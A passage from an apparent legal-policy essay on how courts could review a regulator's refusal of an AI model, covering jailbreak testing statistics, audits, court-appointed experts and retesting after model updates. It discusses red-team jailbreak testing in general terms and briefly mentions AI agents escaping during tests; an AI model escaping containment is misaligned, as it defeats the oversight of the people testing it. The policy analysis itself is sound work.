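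The division suggests more precision than a judge could achieve, because nobody can put a reliable number on either quantity. It also counts only the risk to the party that hands over the evidence, although a list of working jailbreaks could hurt people who have nothing to do with the case. The idea of substitutes is more useful. A regulator can learn a great deal by sending prompts to a model on the developer's servers, without holding the weights, and a developer can check a jailbreak without learning which intelligence agency reported it.

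A party that tests on an opponent's computers can lose its work. In the *New York Times* copyright case, OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The programs and search results on one of them were then deleted, after the *Times* had put in more than 150 hours of work. The two sides blame each other. A regulator that tests a hosted model should keep its own copy of every prompt and answer.

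Developers can cooperate when they want to. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. But neither was trying to keep the other's product off the market.

In the United States, judges normally consider only the administrative record, so the usual exchange of evidence before a trial rarely takes place. A developer has to get the transcripts while the agency is still deciding, because a request first made in court may come too late for the developer to use them.

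### Deference to audit

Judges who cannot assess a test themselves could ask whether someone competent has checked it. Caputo (2026) calls this "deference to audit" in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. The proposal concerns agencies' own use of AI, for example to help decide disability claims, and Caputo does not apply it to decisions to refuse a company's model.

Under his scheme, an agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it relies on, recording what the system is for, how well it performs, how testers tried to make it fail, and every later change. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency had met set standards, a court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw that the audit had missed. Judges would be more sceptical of an agency without an audit.

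The idea adapts fairly naturally to refusals if the auditors examine the regulator's tests. The dossier would then contain the model version, settings, prompts, number of different attacks, transcripts and known weaknesses of the method. Judges are good at noticing when one of these is missing. Officials would have a reason to test properly, because careful work would earn them the deference they now tend to get simply by invoking their expertise.

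Testing AI models directly would be harder for a regulator than in Caputo's original setting, where agencies test tools they use themselves. Those agencies have full access to their tools, but a regulator may have to rely on the developer for access. Caputo expects the cost to stay manageable because one audit of a benefits system can support thousands of decisions. Refusals of AI models will be rare and each will involve a new product, so a regulator would have fewer decisions over which to spread the cost. It could reuse its testing methods, but only until they become inadequate for newer models.

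The most serious difficulty is finding an independent auditor. Caputo's suggestions include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Government Accountability Office. The center is a sensible choice for auditing agencies' own software, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, and Kessler credited it with the analysis behind the June export order. If it also audited that analysis, the department would be checking its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a better choice, although it would need many more people who know how to test models.

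A poor test can also pass an audit because it is well documented. A team could document 1,000 automated single questions perfectly and still learn nothing about what a patient attacker could do. The auditors would have to judge whether the test resembled the danger the regulator feared. If they checked only the paperwork, a court should not presume anything in the regulator's favour.

### Models already on sale

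Comparing a new model with its rivals is easier than comparing Cytori's machines with blood-processing devices was, because a regulator can test two models with the same prompts on the same day. Critics of the June export order relied on such comparisons. The think tank R Street, for example, wrote that the disputed jailbreak technique also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict.

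Equal results from small tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that the regulator in the example got six dangerous answers in 200 attempts from each model. The 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus three percentage points, so the new model's true rate could easily be double the old one's, or half of it. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, the regulator would need more than 5,000 attempts on each model. That would be infeasible in a laboratory trial with people, but with a model it mainly requires computing time and enough different attacks.

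A judge would also have to know which comparison to make. The biology trial compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, so it measured what AI added to internet access, not what a new model adds to an old one. The statute should determine the comparison. If the legal test is whether a model adds to existing danger, rival models are relevant unless Congress excludes them, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act partly does.

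Even a well-matched test that finds equal rates does not show that the new model should go on sale, because the regulator may have been too lenient with the old one.

### Experts who work for the judge

A federal judge who cannot decide between two teams of testers can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which is unrelated to section 706 of the APA. Both sides can question the expert, who does not depend on either side for a fee or a future contract.

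The best-known example shows the method's strengths but also how slow it can be. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four scientists to examine whether the implants caused certain diseases. The panel took two years, longer than many AI models stay on the market, and reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that the implants caused them.

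An expert on AI models could work much faster, because rerunning 1,200 attempts takes much less work than reviewing the medical literature. But the rule against new evidence would also limit what this expert could do. In an ordinary challenge to an agency, a court-appointed expert could explain the tests in the record to the judge, and perhaps point out that 1,000 attempts were really 50. If the expert ran a new test and the judge decided the case on it, the judge would be replacing the agency's decision, so the judge would normally have to send the case back for the agency to run the test.

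Court-appointed experts would be most useful where the judge decides the facts, as under Anthropic's draft bill. They would also suit hearings on secret evidence, if they had security clearances. Few people understand advanced models, hold a clearance and have never worked for a leading AI laboratory or the government's own testers, so disputes over the appointment might take longer than the test itself.

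### When the model changes

A developer can quickly change a model or its filters after testing, whereas a drug stays the same after its trials, so a test result describes only one version of the model with one set of safeguards. Cen and colleagues warn that developers often update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version that caused a problem. A developer that wants to challenge a refusal should have to preserve the version the regulator tested. If it does not, a court could reasonably assume that a new test would not have helped the developer's case.

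A change to a model can also make a refusal out of date, as Anthropic's new filter arguably did in June. But a developer could abuse an unlimited right to a retest by making a trivial change every week and demanding that officials start again. Caputo addresses a similar problem in government software by requiring new process only after a "material" change. He would ask whether the change affects the results, the system's reasoning, the people it treats differently or its basic design. For a refused model, the effect on results matters most. The developer could run the regulator's original test on the new version and get a retest if dangerous answers had clearly become rarer.

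The retest should use new attacks. A filter trained on six known jailbreaks will probably stop all six, but that is very little evidence that it would stop a seventh. A regulator therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold some prompts, even from an honest developer. It could give the developer the attacks that succeeded, so that the developer can check them and fix the weaknesses they exposed, and show the withheld prompts to an independent expert.

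The same reasoning applies to approvals. If a developer gets approval to release a model and then makes it much more capable or removes a filter, the old tests no longer support the approval.

### Which of the three conclusions follows

The case for stricter review is the weakest, because judges can already look hard at test results. They have good reason to do so with a claim such as "this model gave dangerous instructions in 3% of attempts", since somebody can repeat the measurement, and the deference in *Baltimore Gas* was for predictions and not for simple findings of fact. Even the best available test leaves it uncertain what attackers will do, how much a dangerous answer helps them and how much risk the public should accept, and judges have no special skill at answering those questions.

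Stricter review could also backfire. If it applied whenever an agency had tested a model, officials would have a reason not to test. If it applied whenever a test was possible, it would cover nearly every refusal, including those in which the real dispute was about foreign intelligence. It also would not always help developers, because a safety group challenging a regulator's approval of a model could ask for the same close review and point out that 1,000 clean attempts prove little.

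Applying the present standard to better evidence is easier to defend, and it would often be enough. Under *State Farm*, the regulator in the example already has to explain why it preferred the 200-attempt test. It could not answer that two tests sometimes disagree by chance, because the statistics rule out that explanation. But this approach depends on somebody producing the evidence, and the Pentagon put no test results in its record against Anthropic.

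The argument best supports a duty to test before refusing, which would fill that gap. A basic test costs little compared with taking a widely used model off the market. The duty also leaves policy to officials, who could still refuse a model after a worrying result or explain why a reassuring one was not decisive.

American courts probably cannot impose a firm duty to test without a statute. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the US Supreme Court told judges not to impose procedures on agencies beyond those the law requires. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), it held that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct their own studies. Courts can still reject an agency's poor explanation for acting without evidence. The Tameside duty gives English judges more freedom to require testing.

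Congress would have to allow exceptions. A regulator cannot test a model if the developer refuses access, and it should not have to wait for results when an attack is under way. It could issue a temporary order and test the model while the order is in effect. Some tests are also dangerous, as the escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents showed, so a small agency without secure facilities might be right to leave certain experiments to others.

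The duty should not require certainty either. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, although it said in the *GPT-5 System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A government should need more justification to restrict somebody else's product than a company needs to restrict its own, but it would be odd to make officials wait for proof that a careful developer would act without.

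The amount of testing required should depend on the restriction. A few hundred varied attacks, with transcripts and a matched test of one or two rival models, might be enough to justify a 30-day pause. A permanent ban should require much more, including a response to the developer's own results. For export orders, where the government has acted fastest, Congress would also have to let courts enforce the duty to test, despite section 4821.
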